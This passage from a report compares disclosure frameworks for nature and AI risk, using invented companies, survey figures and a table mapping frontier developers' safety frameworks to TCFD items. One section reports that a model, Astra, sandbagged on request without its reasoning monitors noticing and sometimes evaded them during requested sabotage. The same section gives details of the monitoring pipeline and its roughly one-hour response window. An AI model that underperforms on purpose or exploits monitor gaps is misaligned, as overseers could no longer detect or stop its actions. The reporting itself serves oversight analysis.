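Next it assesses the risks. At that rate a third of the marsh will be gone in 20 years. Saltmarsh's engineers think bad floods would then come every five years instead of every ten in the high-warming scenario. If each flood costs $6 million, the average annual loss doubles from $0.6 million to $1.2 million. The government might also refuse the next dredging permit.

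Finally, the company prepares a response and a report. Smaller barges that need no dredging would cost an extra $0.4 million a year, less than the $0.6 million that the additional floods would eventually cost. The board approves the barges, sets a target for the area of marsh and publishes both.

If the barges cost $0.8 million instead, Saltmarsh would do better financially by letting the marsh disappear. If local fishers relied on the marsh as a nursery for young fish, a report for investors could leave out their losses unless the fishers might sue or block the permit, but a report on impacts would have to include any serious losses.

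### Scenarios without a 2°C

The TNFD relies more on narrative than the TCFD did. The ISSB staff paper *Information about the use of nature-related scenario analysis* (2026) reports that the TNFD's definition of a scenario calls for a story with main events, actors and motives. Companies should briefly describe the stories they used, the time horizons and what they learned.

In December 2022, almost 200 governments adopted a counterpart to the Paris Agreement for nature, the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which aims to halt and reverse nature loss by 2030. But the framework doesn't reduce to one number that a company could put in a model, and the ISSB's staff listed the many local, national and global goals for nature among the difficulties of building scenarios.

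They also found no ready-made quantitative scenarios for nature like the ones central banks and the International Energy Agency publish for climate. Data is often missing or inconsistent. Tipping points are also local, so Saltmarsh could not use a global model of species loss to work out how much dredging its marsh can survive. Some of the more advanced companies adapt the NGFS's climate scenarios, so their nature scenarios may have the same faults.

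In practice, companies keep the exercise small. Of four pilot companies in the TNFD's guidance, three looked at particular locations, commodities or supply chains, and only one tested its whole business model. A limited exercise is a sensible way to learn about a marsh or a cocoa region, but it doesn't show whether the company's strategy is resilient.

### Who uses it, and which items do they skip?

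When the TNFD published its first status report in 2025, 620 organisations from more than 50 countries had publicly committed to start reporting along its lines, and over 500 reports showed some alignment, according to Slaughter and May's *Two years on where is the TNFD now*. By November 2025 the number of adopters had reached 733, according to Accounting Today's *ISSB to take over work of TNFD on nature-related financial disclosures*. Few large American companies take part. Morrison (2025), in *TNFD Releases Inaugural Status Report*, cites a count that found 1% of reporting companies in the Russell 1000 index applied the recommendations.

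Companies that report cover 8.7 of the 14 items on average, according to Linklaters' *TNFD two years on*. That is a higher share than the TCFD's 5.3 out of 11, but the TCFD's figure came from a broad review of public companies, many of which had never promised to use the format. In its status report, the TNFD (2025) found that 11% to 36% of companies that reported at least one item covered all 14, depending on the sample. Morrison noted that the TNFD discouraged readers from treating such data as evidence of quality.

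The National University of Singapore studied a wider sample, the 50 largest listed companies in each of 14 Asia-Pacific jurisdictions. The Business Times' *Fewer than a third of big Asia-Pacific companies use key nature disclosure* (2026) reports that the share of companies with TNFD-aligned disclosures rose from 13% to 29% in two years, and reached 72% in both Japan and South Korea. Rates for individual items varied widely.

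| TNFD item | Share of 700 companies |
|---|---|
| Human rights and engagement (Governance C) | 73% |
| Effects on the business (Strategy B) | 65% |
| Management's role (Governance B) | 64% |
| Issues over the short, medium and long term (Strategy A) | 18% |
| Metrics for risks and opportunities (Metrics A) | 17% |
| Resilience under different scenarios (Strategy C) | 8% |

The item that the TNFD added for affected people has the highest rate in the table, at 73%. Only 29% of companies follow the TNFD, so many of those reporting on this item were probably reusing human rights policies they already had. The university's researchers made a similar point about governance and process disclosures in general, which companies can often adapt from existing routines. It is also hard to tell from an engagement policy whether anyone listened to the fishers.

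Although only 18% of companies had identified the issues over the three time horizons, 65% described how nature affects their business. Some of the 65% must have described the effects in very general terms.

EY (2025) studied 435 companies and found a similar gap between coverage (mentioning a subject) and alignment (meeting the recommendations). Governance did best, with 87% coverage but only 31% alignment. Metrics and targets had the lowest alignment, at 22%.

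Estimates for resilience differ as much as they did for climate. The TNFD's 2025 status report put the rate of disclosure at 53–55%, while early findings for its 2026 report suggest that 140 of 661 companies, or 21%, used scenario analysis to assess resilience. The 2025 figure counts any disclosure on resilience, while the 2026 figure counts only a particular use of scenarios, which the ISSB's staff identified with the help of AI, so the gap probably doesn't mean that companies got much worse in a year. Among companies in the 2026 review that used scenarios for any purpose, only 19% did a comprehensive analysis covering several pressures on nature.

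As with climate, then, companies report readily on their committees and policies, and seldom on whether their strategy would survive.

### Objections to the TNFD

Civil society groups have objected that companies wrote the rules for their own reports. All 40 members of the Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD) came from companies and financial institutions, which supports the complaint. The TNFD did analyse more than 3,400 pieces of feedback, work with scientific and conservation organisations, and hold discussions with Indigenous leaders and civil society groups, but these groups could only advise and had no seat on the Taskforce. Its co-chairs said the result balanced the science against what companies could do at reasonable cost within an annual reporting cycle. A taskforce that included fishers or forest communities might have struck that balance differently.

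Critics also consider the investor's view of materiality too narrow. The TNFD's second approach improves on the TCFD by covering impacts, but the company or its government decides whether to use it. Two companies dredging the same marsh could therefore both follow the TNFD even if only one reported the effect on fishers.

The complaint about weak metrics is harder to answer. The TNFD published a core set of global metrics and a longer optional list, and argued in its status report that companies could start with existing metrics. These metrics help a company track one site over time, but they are less useful to an investor comparing a cement maker that damages a marsh with one that drains a river. No choice of metrics is likely to solve that problem completely, but requiring figures for each site would at least stop companies from hiding a bad site in a good total.

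### The ISSB takes over

In November 2025 the ISSB announced that it would write its own nature requirements, drawing on the TNFD's work. The TNFD agreed to finish its technical work by the third quarter of 2026 and then support the ISSB.

The ISSB chose a practice statement, which is weaker than a standard, saying this would cause less disruption while companies and governments were still adopting its existing standards (ISSB, 2026). Its chair, Emmanuel Faber, said that reporting material nature risks is "not optional" because IFRS S1 already requires it, according to ESG Today's *ISSB Decides to Develop Non-Mandatory Nature-Related Reporting Requirements*. The practice statement would explain how to report them. The Nature Positive Initiative (2026) offered its support but wants a mandatory standard as soon as possible.

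The ISSB's staff advised against requiring companies to use scenario analysis to assess their resilience to nature risks, because the methods were immature and investors had seen few examples. But 49 of the 75 investors who answered the ISSB's surveys said they would consider such information material. In May 2026, seven of the ISSB's 12 members voted for a requirement like the one in IFRS S2 (ISSB, 2026). Companies may learn scenario analysis by having to do it, as the TCFD had hoped, but Britain's experience with compulsory climate reports suggests that some will write a paragraph without doing any analysis.

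The ISSB published its draft practice statement on 22 October 2026 and is accepting comments until 19 February 2027. Companies could ignore the practice statement and still claim to comply with ISSB standards, though governments could make it compulsory, according to The Legal 500's *Global Sustainability & ESG Insights* (2026). The ISSB is asking whether it should issue a full standard instead.

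The draft keeps much of what the TNFD had to add. KPMG's *ISSB nature reporting* lists proposals on site-level information and on engagement with Indigenous Peoples and local communities. Companies would also have to report the amount and percentage of their assets or activities vulnerable to nature risks. But the ISSB, unlike the TNFD, writes only for investors.

AI is more like nature than climate in this respect, because nobody can add a model's skill at biology to its skill at hacking and get a meaningful total. The TNFD's experience suggests that the four headings would be easy to copy for AI. It would be harder to choose what to measure, decide which models and uses to report on separately, and include the people at risk in the report.

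## Who has proposed this structure for AI, and what would it require?

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations*, a draft from July 2026, proposes something close to a TCFD report for AI. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that writes guidance on responsible AI with companies, academics and civil society groups. The draft is for any company that develops, sells or uses AI, from Google to a hospital. Its four headings come from current sustainability standards, including the ISSB's. It mentions the TCFD only in an annex, as one of the efforts the ISSB built on.

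The draft defines AI risks and opportunities by their effect on the company's own prospects, such as its cash flows or cost of borrowing, much as the TCFD did for climate. It adds impacts, which are the effects the company's AI could have on people, society and the environment. These include effects that have not happened yet, are unintended or cannot be reversed.

### The ten items

The table sets the TCFD's eleven items against the draft's ten, which carry numbers instead of letters.

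| TCFD item | Item in the AI draft | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (a): board oversight | Governance 1 | Suggests saying whether directors understand AI and sign off risk assessments |
| Governance (b): management's role | Governance 2 | Suggests linking executives' evaluations to AI results, with penalties for broken commitments |
| Strategy (a): risks and opportunities | Strategy 1 | Merged with the item below |
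| Strategy (b): effects on the business | Strategy 1 | Adds legal liability and reliance on other companies' AI |
| Strategy (c): resilience under different scenarios | None | |
| Risk management (a): identifying risks | Management 1 | Suggests ranking harms by how many people they affect, how grave they are and whether anyone can undo them |
| Risk management (b): managing risks | Management 2 | Adds staff, budgets and remedies for people harmed |
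| Risk management (c): fit with overall risk management | Management 1 | Merged with identifying risks |
| Metrics and targets (a): metrics | Metrics 2 | Offers examples and lets the company choose |
| Metrics and targets (b): emissions | None | No single AI figure takes its place |
| Metrics and targets (c): targets and performance | Metrics 3 | Asks for the goals, but not directly for results against them |

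The draft's other three items cover impacts (Strategy 2), the views of affected people and other stakeholders (Strategy 3), and how the company tracks whether its approach works (Metrics 1). For Strategy 3, the draft suggests reporting what people said as well as how the company consulted them. That would be harder to answer by citing an existing policy than the TNFD's item on engagement is.

Partnership on AI considers AI metrics immature and thinks many impacts do not suit numbers. It suggests some possible metrics, including incident reports, audit results and the percentage of revenue from high-risk uses. This caution fairly reflects the state of measurement, but among climate disclosures, emissions reporting had the best evidence of changing what companies did. The draft could still have asked every company for one or two simple figures with common definitions, such as the number of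 serious AI incidents in the year.

The draft also drops the TCFD's exemption of governance and risk management from the materiality test. Companies are to disregard any requirement, under any heading, that would produce immaterial information, so a company that considers AI immaterial could report nothing about it, not even how it reached that view. Like the TNFD, the draft can be used with either the investor's view of materiality or the wider one, depending on the standards the company already follows.

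### What the missing resilience item would have added

The draft has no item on scenarios. The closest items are a question about how durable a company's AI advantages are "given the pace of change" and a suggestion to pay attention to unknown risks. Resiliency appears once in the draft, as a quality of AI systems rather than of the company's strategy.

Marlpit Insurance, another invented company, shows what a reader could miss because of this omission. It settles 600,000 household claims a year with an AI model that it rents from a developer for $3 a claim, and it has let most of its claims staff go. Its annual profit is $40 million. Under Strategy 1, Marlpit could truthfully report that it has cut its costs with AI and relies on an outside supplier, but an investor couldn't tell from this how much trouble the company could be in.

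Suppose the developer withdraws the model for six months after a security incident. Marlpit has to pay agency staff $60 for each of 300,000 claims, which raises the cost of handling them from $0.9 million to $18 million. The extra $17.1 million is more than 40% of a year's profit. The draft doesn't call for this calculation, though the result might lead the board to pay for a second supplier or keep some of its experienced staff.

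Partnership on AI does not explain why it omitted the TCFD's resilience item. It may have had good practical reasons, since companies answered that item less often than any other and AI has no standard scenarios. But the item matters more in a fast-moving field, because a list of risks can be out of date before the next annual report.

### Proposals for American annual reports

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues at the Social Science Research Council's AI Disclosures Project proposed a permanent AI section for Form 10-K, the annual report that listed companies file in the United States. They modeled it on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk and to report a material attack within four business days.

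The new section would cover:

- strategy: where AI fits in the business, and why;
- governance: which managers and directors answer for it;
- risk management: how the company tests and monitors its systems, introduces changes and responds to failures;
- dependencies: which outside models, data sources and cloud providers the company could not easily do without.

Three of these match the TCFD's headings, although the proposal did not come from the TCFD. It has dependencies in place of metrics and targets, so Marlpit would have to disclose that it relied on one model supplier. Strauss and colleagues want investors to learn what a company plans to do when something goes wrong. That requirement is closer to the TCFD's resilience disclosure than Partnership on AI's draft is, though it does not call for scenarios. Companies would also tag the main facts in machine-readable form so that analysts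 could compare them.

Companies would report AI incidents between annual reports under a new item on Form 8-K, the notice for important events. Examples include a model that misprices loans or the sudden loss of an outside model like Marlpit's. Companies would report an incident only if it meaningfully affected the business, so a change in what a model can do would not be enough.

To show that a gap exists, the researchers collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K notices that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned deals and financial results, and few dealt with safety. A language model classified about two-thirds of the notices with enough text as positive. This evidence supports the case for an incident item better than that for an annual section, because companies normally describe their risks in the 10-K, which the dataset does not cover.

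The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has asked for less. Its members voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend guidance on AI disclosure, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Companies would define "artificial intelligence", describe how the board oversees it, if at all, and report how they are deploying it. They would also report any material effects on internal operations separately from those on consumers.

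The SEC Investor Advisory Committee's recommendations cover the governance part of the TCFD format and some of the strategy part. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) objected that the committee had left out the risks of using AI and the effects of AI used by competitors, suppliers and others. It cited a lawsuit in which Reddit's shareholders accuse the company of playing down the effect of Google's AI on its business. A report limited to Reddit's own AI systems would have missed that effect.

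The committee can only advise, and the SEC seems unlikely to take this advice. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins told the meeting that existing rules let investors learn how AI affects companies. In July 2026, he said in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (Atkins, 2026) that he wanted the SEC's general disclosure rules to draw out material information with fewer overly prescriptive items, whereas a new section on AI would add requirements.

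### What large companies disclose now

Companies report AI risks without a common format. Strauss and colleagues cite an Arize AI count that found 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their latest 10-Ks in 2024. They also cite academic research that found the AI risk sections of Netflix, Motorola and Salesforce superficial.

Before writing its draft, Partnership on AI reviewed more than 200 reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 others, using the latest versions available on 31 July 2025 (Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*). The reviewers recorded whether each company covered a topic, counted borderline cases as covered, and did not score quality.

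| Topic | Share of 50 companies |
|---|---|
| Risk of breaking laws or regulations on technology | 84% |
| Cyberattacks, data loss and system failures | 80% |
| Board discussion of AI | 58% |
| Effects on workers | 32% |
| Risks and opportunities from suppliers' use of AI | 20% |
| What stakeholders said | 10% |
| Effects on national or global security | 6% |

Companies wrote most about the risks they could be sued for omitting. They were much more likely to describe how they consulted people than what those people told them. Many named a risk such as bias without discussing how likely or severe it was, and they reported effects on people almost entirely in words rather than numbers.

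In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) took a larger sample and asked which specific risks companies acknowledge. The researchers, most of them at MIT FutureTech, chose the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 165 terms related to AI and its risks. A language model matched passages to 24 risks in a standard list, and a human reviewer then checked the result for every company and risk.

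Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. For the top 1,000, the researchers estimate 62%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Companies in the top 100 most often acknowledged discrimination (41%), followed by the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks (35%). Only 4% acknowledged that AI systems might develop dangerous capabilities, and none acknowledged that a race between developers could lead them to neglect safety. In an earlier survey, 272 experts had rated both risks among the most severe. Across all 24 risks, the study found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

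The companies that build general-purpose AI were more forthcoming about some risks. Of the 13 in the top 100, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. With so few companies, one more would have raised that last share to 23%. The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which had no listed shares. The researchers excluded model cards, which are documents about individual models where a developer may well discuss misalignment. The 15% therefore measures how many of these large companies mention misalignment in their general reports, and it doesn't show that the others ignore it.

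The study also found that companies rarely linked the risks they acknowledged to the safeguards they reported. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some safeguard but only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported safeguards without acknowledging a risk.

Saeri and colleagues propose a common list of risks in three tiers. Every large company would report on a few widely shared risks, such as cyberattacks that use AI, on the risks to which its industry is especially vulnerable, and on those for which its role in AI makes it responsible. A bank that deploys AI would report on cyberattacks, fraud, and the problems that arise when several AI systems interact, and would say which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could not meet these requirements by describing its committees as easily as it can meet the TCFD's four headings.

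The researchers base their argument on the history of climate reporting, which they say moved from scattered voluntary reports to measurement, then to a common framework, and finally to legal duties that changed behaviour. The last step is less well supported than it sounds, because their evidence for it is the British emissions rule, which did not use the TCFD's later framework.

### Would any of these proposals cover catastrophic risk?

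A supermarket that uses AI to order stock and a developer that trains frontier models need different reports. Readers of the supermarket's report mostly want to know about costs, errors, jobs and privacy. Readers of the developer's report also need to know whether its models could help cause a disaster.

Suppose a frontier developer finds that its newest model could help people make a biological weapon, but nobody has misused the model yet. The table shows what the developer would probably have to report under each proposal.

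| Proposal | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | The possible harm to people, if it reports on impacts; otherwise only what the danger could mean for the company |
| Strauss and colleagues | The danger, in the annual section, if it is material to investors; no incident notice until the business feels an effect |
| SEC committee | How the board oversees AI, but not the danger itself |
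| Saeri and colleagues | The risk of weapons misuse, and the safeguards against it, because of the company's role as a developer |

The four proposals borrow the TCFD's general approach to company reporting, or something like it, but none requires developers to report on scenarios, the part of the TCFD format designed for an uncertain future. A developer could follow all four without explaining what it would do if its next model were far more capable than expected, or if thieves stole its current one.

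Partnership on AI did not intend its draft to contain all of this information. An annex sets out who would read which document. Safety researchers would rely on system cards and incident reports and make only limited use of investor filings. That division makes sense for technical detail, but people who read only the filings can miss important results. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that companies' formal reports sometimes mentioned system cards but did not include their findings. They left open whether the findings belong in those reports. A short summary of the most serious ones surely does, since a director or investor may never open a system card.

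An annual filing also covers only companies that have to file one. Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse parts of a 2012 law that let large companies stay private for longer. That law raised the general threshold for registering with the SEC from 500 shareholders to 2,000, and an investment vehicle with many backers can count as one shareholder. Under their proposal, a company would have to start reporting once it had raised a set amount, perhaps $1 billion, through private share sales. This change may prove unnecessary for OpenAI and Anthropic. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* discusses their stock market flotations, and a listing in the United States would bring either company under the SEC's existing reporting rules, though it would still have to disclose only what mattered to investors.

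### Objections and replies

Companies may respond to any of these proposals with generic text, as they did to the TCFD. Partnership on AI tries to prevent this with pointed questions under each heading. It warns that long descriptions of internal structures will probably not be material to readers, and suggests that companies state who on the board is responsible for AI and what would cause a problem to reach them. The questions are good, but companies gave the TCFD generic answers despite its detailed guidance. Strauss and colleagues would rely on enforcement. They believe the cyber rule improved disclosure because the SEC also prosecuted companies, though they give no figures for the improvement.

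A second complaint is that reports for investors neglect everyone else. Partnership on AI replies that its draft is one tool among several, with system cards and reports to regulators serving other readers. Strauss and colleagues defend the investor's view more directly, arguing that courts, boards and investors already understand the idea of a material effect on a business, whereas technical thresholds for AI capabilities are arbitrary. They concede that no disclosure system will fix every AI risk. Their argument works well for Marlpit, which loses money when its model fails, but badly for a biological weapon, where the first material incident could be the catastrophe itself.

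Opponents at the SEC mainly object to duplication. Atkins thinks a special rule would only lengthen the checklist, because companies must already disclose material AI risks. Partnership on AI partly agrees, and presents its draft as help with existing standards instead of a new one. The SEC's committee also wanted to fit its guidance into existing disclosure items, according to an extract from its draft in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025). The two sides disagree about whether the general rules are working. Hester Peirce, another SEC commissioner, suggested that AI disclosures differ because companies use AI differently, and asked why the rules should "force conformity". But this does not explain the large differences that Allison-Hope and colleagues found even between similar companies in the same industry.

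Peirce also worried that asking about board oversight would push companies to create oversight they do not need. She may be right about supermarkets, but the TCFD hoped the question would prompt companies to add oversight, and that would be a good reason to ask it of a frontier developer with no director responsible for catastrophic risk.

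## How do frontier developers' published reports fit the four headings?

Frontier developers already publish much of what the TCFD format would require, though they do not report in that format. The table below uses the eleven items to sort what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish, with catastrophic risk from AI in place of climate risk. "Full" means that the documents cover the item, "partial" that they leave out a large part of it, and "absent" that they mention it only in passing or not at all.

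The Anthropic column follows the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists what each risk report must contain. OpenAI's answers are spread across its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Google DeepMind column covers only the company's safety framework, and its reports on individual models may fill some of the gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework alongside eleven others.

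| TCFD item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (a): board oversight | Full. The board receives every risk report and approves policy changes. | Full. Stelling and colleagues quote a rule that lets a board committee review decisions and the board itself reverse them. | Absent. The framework mentions unnamed "corporate governance bodies". |
| Governance (b): management's role | Full. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. | Full. Stelling and colleagues describe a safety group that advises the company's leaders. | Partial. There are rules for go-ahead decisions but no executive risk officer. |
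| Strategy (a): risks and opportunities over time | Partial. Four kinds of danger, without set time horizons. | Partial. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds, without set time horizons. | Partial. Four kinds of danger, without set time horizons. |
| Strategy (b): effects on the business | Partial. Reports must justify decisions to go ahead but need not give financial effects. | Partial. OpenAI's post describes delays and the computing cost of monitoring. | Not scored |
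| Strategy (c): resilience under different scenarios | Partial. The policy covers three situations involving competitors. | Partial. Stelling and colleagues note a clause on competitors' practices. | Not scored |
| Risk management (a): identifying and assessing risks | Partial. Reports must explain the choice of dangers, but the policy has no process for finding new kinds. | Partial. Stelling and colleagues found criteria for including a danger, but not why others fail them. | Partial. There is no process for finding new kinds of danger. |
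| Risk management (b): managing risks | Full. Reports must list each model's safeguards and discuss how well they work. | Full. OpenAI's system card covers safeguards for internal use and for release. | Partial. The framework sets security levels but only suggests safeguards for release. |
| Risk management (c): fit with overall risk management | Partial. Separate policies cover other harms and legal duties. | Partial. OpenAI's governance framework explains how its two frameworks overlap. | Absent. One remark that the framework complements Google's other practices. |
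| Metrics and targets (a): metrics | Full. Reports must give test results for every model they cover. | Full. OpenAI's system card gives many test results. | Absent. The framework does not commit the company to publishing results. |
| Metrics and targets (b): a common figure, like emissions | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Metrics and targets (c): targets and performance | Full. The company sets public goals and grades itself. | Partial. OpenAI's post sets a target time for alerts but gives no results. | Partial. The framework names security levels to reach. |

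Anthropic and OpenAI answer ten of the eleven items at least in part, while companies reporting on climate answer about five on average. This comparison makes the developers' reporting look better than it is. The TCFD lets companies choose their own metrics, so a developer gets a "full" rating for publishing any serious set of test results, even if they are hard to compare with anyone else's. Anthropic's ratings are also based on what its policy requires, and a particular risk report could fall short of that.

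### From a danger to a safeguard

All three companies choose dangers to watch, set capability thresholds, test their models against them, and add safeguards when a model reaches one. They differ in how much they decide in advance.

Anthropic specifies the dangers it looks for but not the tests for them. One of its thresholds concerns new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic dropped specific tests for its thresholds in 2024 because a fixed test could miss a new danger or raise an alarm too early. It now requires an argument instead, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

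As models improve, it gets harder to show that they have not crossed a risk threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although its policy required such a case only once a model had crossed the threshold.

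OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels called High and Critical. Staff put test results in one report and planned safeguards in another, and an internal safety group reviews both before management decides. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in 2025 that it would publish both reports with each new model.

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting its files, and testing its behaviour before staff could use it.

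OpenAI also monitors the model's work. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Even if these targets are met, an agent could therefore carry on for about an hour after the first detection. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

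Astra also shows why describing a safeguard is not enough. Much of the monitoring depends on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it did so and the monitors did not detect it. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage testers had requested. But the overview also reported that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. Both findings belong under risk management, and a company that described only its monitoring system would mislead its readers.

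Google DeepMind puts more weight on theft. Its framework takes security levels from RAND, the research institute, and gives a reason for each. For example, someone who stole a model able to speed up AI research could use it to build more powerful ones, so the framework recommends substantially stronger security for such a model. The framework sets no level of acceptable risk for misalignment, because the company regards its misalignment thresholds as exploratory.

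Stelling and colleagues studied twelve developers and found that none had set a measurable standard for its protections against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round a model's refusals may succeed. None had stated the highest probability of disaster it would accept. Fellside Glass, the invented company from the scenario chapters, could find the carbon price at which its plan failed only because it had first defined failure as losing more than $50 million a year. A developer that has not defined failure cannot do the equivalent calculation, and readers of its reports cannot check whether its safeguards are good enough.

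### Why the numbers do not compare

The Astra system card contains many figures. One test measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. OpenAI reported a rise from 96.23% to 99.79%, so an attacker who used to succeed about 38 times in 1,000 would now succeed about twice.

Such figures are much harder to follow over several years. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because it changes the tests, graders and policies behind them. It has dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models do too well on them. It built another set of tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates overstate how often things go wrong in ordinary use. Its test of resistance to known attacks used attacks designed to beat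 earlier models, which makes Astra look better beside them. OpenAI explains all this in the card, but a reader who copied only the scores into a spreadsheet would lose the explanation.

Some results are given as ratios without the underlying counts. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but the launch overview does not give the number of flags. The result would be much more reassuring if Sol had drawn 20 flags than if it had drawn 2,000.

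Comparing developers is harder still, because they define the same danger differently. OpenAI and Anthropic both watch for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One of OpenAI's thresholds is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress, where automated research plausibly caused much of the change and further acceleration is plausible.

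Suppose, for illustration, that a developer needed ten months per generation in 2024, which was also its normal pace before AI did much of the research.

| Months per generation | Has it reached OpenAI's speed (two months)? | Has it reached Anthropic's speed (five months)? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |

At four months per generation, Anthropic could report that a model had crossed its threshold while OpenAI truthfully reported that the same model had not crossed OpenAI's. This example simplifies both companies' rules. Anthropic also compares the pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations, and it would also count the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost.

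By "double", Anthropic means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. If computing power and the efficiency of the methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Fitting two such years of progress into one gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), though a reader might expect 18-fold.

The companies' definitions of disaster differ even more. OpenAI's starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, starts at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a financial threshold at least a hundred times lower.

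Ratings also hide differences between models. OpenAI gave the same Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it released to vetted customers in November. The model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A security team can learn more from a count of real flaws than from a label. But the count depends on how long people searched and where, so two developers would have to agree on the search before they could compare counts.

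OpenAI has suggested a common measure called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. OpenAI would use it, along with other tests, to set limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity could become something like an emissions figure if every developer ran the test on the same hidden text, held by an independent body. Even then,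 it would measure general ability, which is only a rough guide to danger.

### How twelve frameworks scored

The study by Stelling and colleagues is the closest thing to the FRC's reviews of climate reports. The researchers, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One criterion is whether the company has described the most risk it will accept. One or more researchers scored each framework, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

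The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, and its average of 34% was the highest overall. The "best of all" column shows what a company would score if it copied the strongest commitment any of the twelve companies made on each criterion.

| Group | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
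| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Governance has by far the largest gap between the median and the best. Companies could close much of it without new science by copying one another's committees, audits and protections for staff who report problems. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, probably because nobody yet knows how to do some of it well.

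The low governance scores contrast with climate reports, which tend to be strongest on process. They differ because the TCFD asks a company to describe whatever oversight it has, while many of SaferAI's governance criteria depend on whether a particular safeguard exists. Seven of the twelve companies, for example, scored zero on the internal audit criterion. If an AI template copied the TCFD's wording, the same companies could write a page on governance and appear to do well.

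The scores call for some caution. SaferAI based the criteria on a risk management framework that its own staff had helped write and that drew on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a young industry was bound to score low. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study measures only what companies promise, so it misses broken promises and good practices that companies keep private. It gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating site that also considers research and other publications, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

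A developer can also change its framework just as a model exceeds one of its thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded a threshold in the company's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds.

The two highest scorers have changed their rules since the study. The researchers scored Anthropic's old policy, which began with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite commits the company to delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in others. This change would probably lower its score for stopping development.

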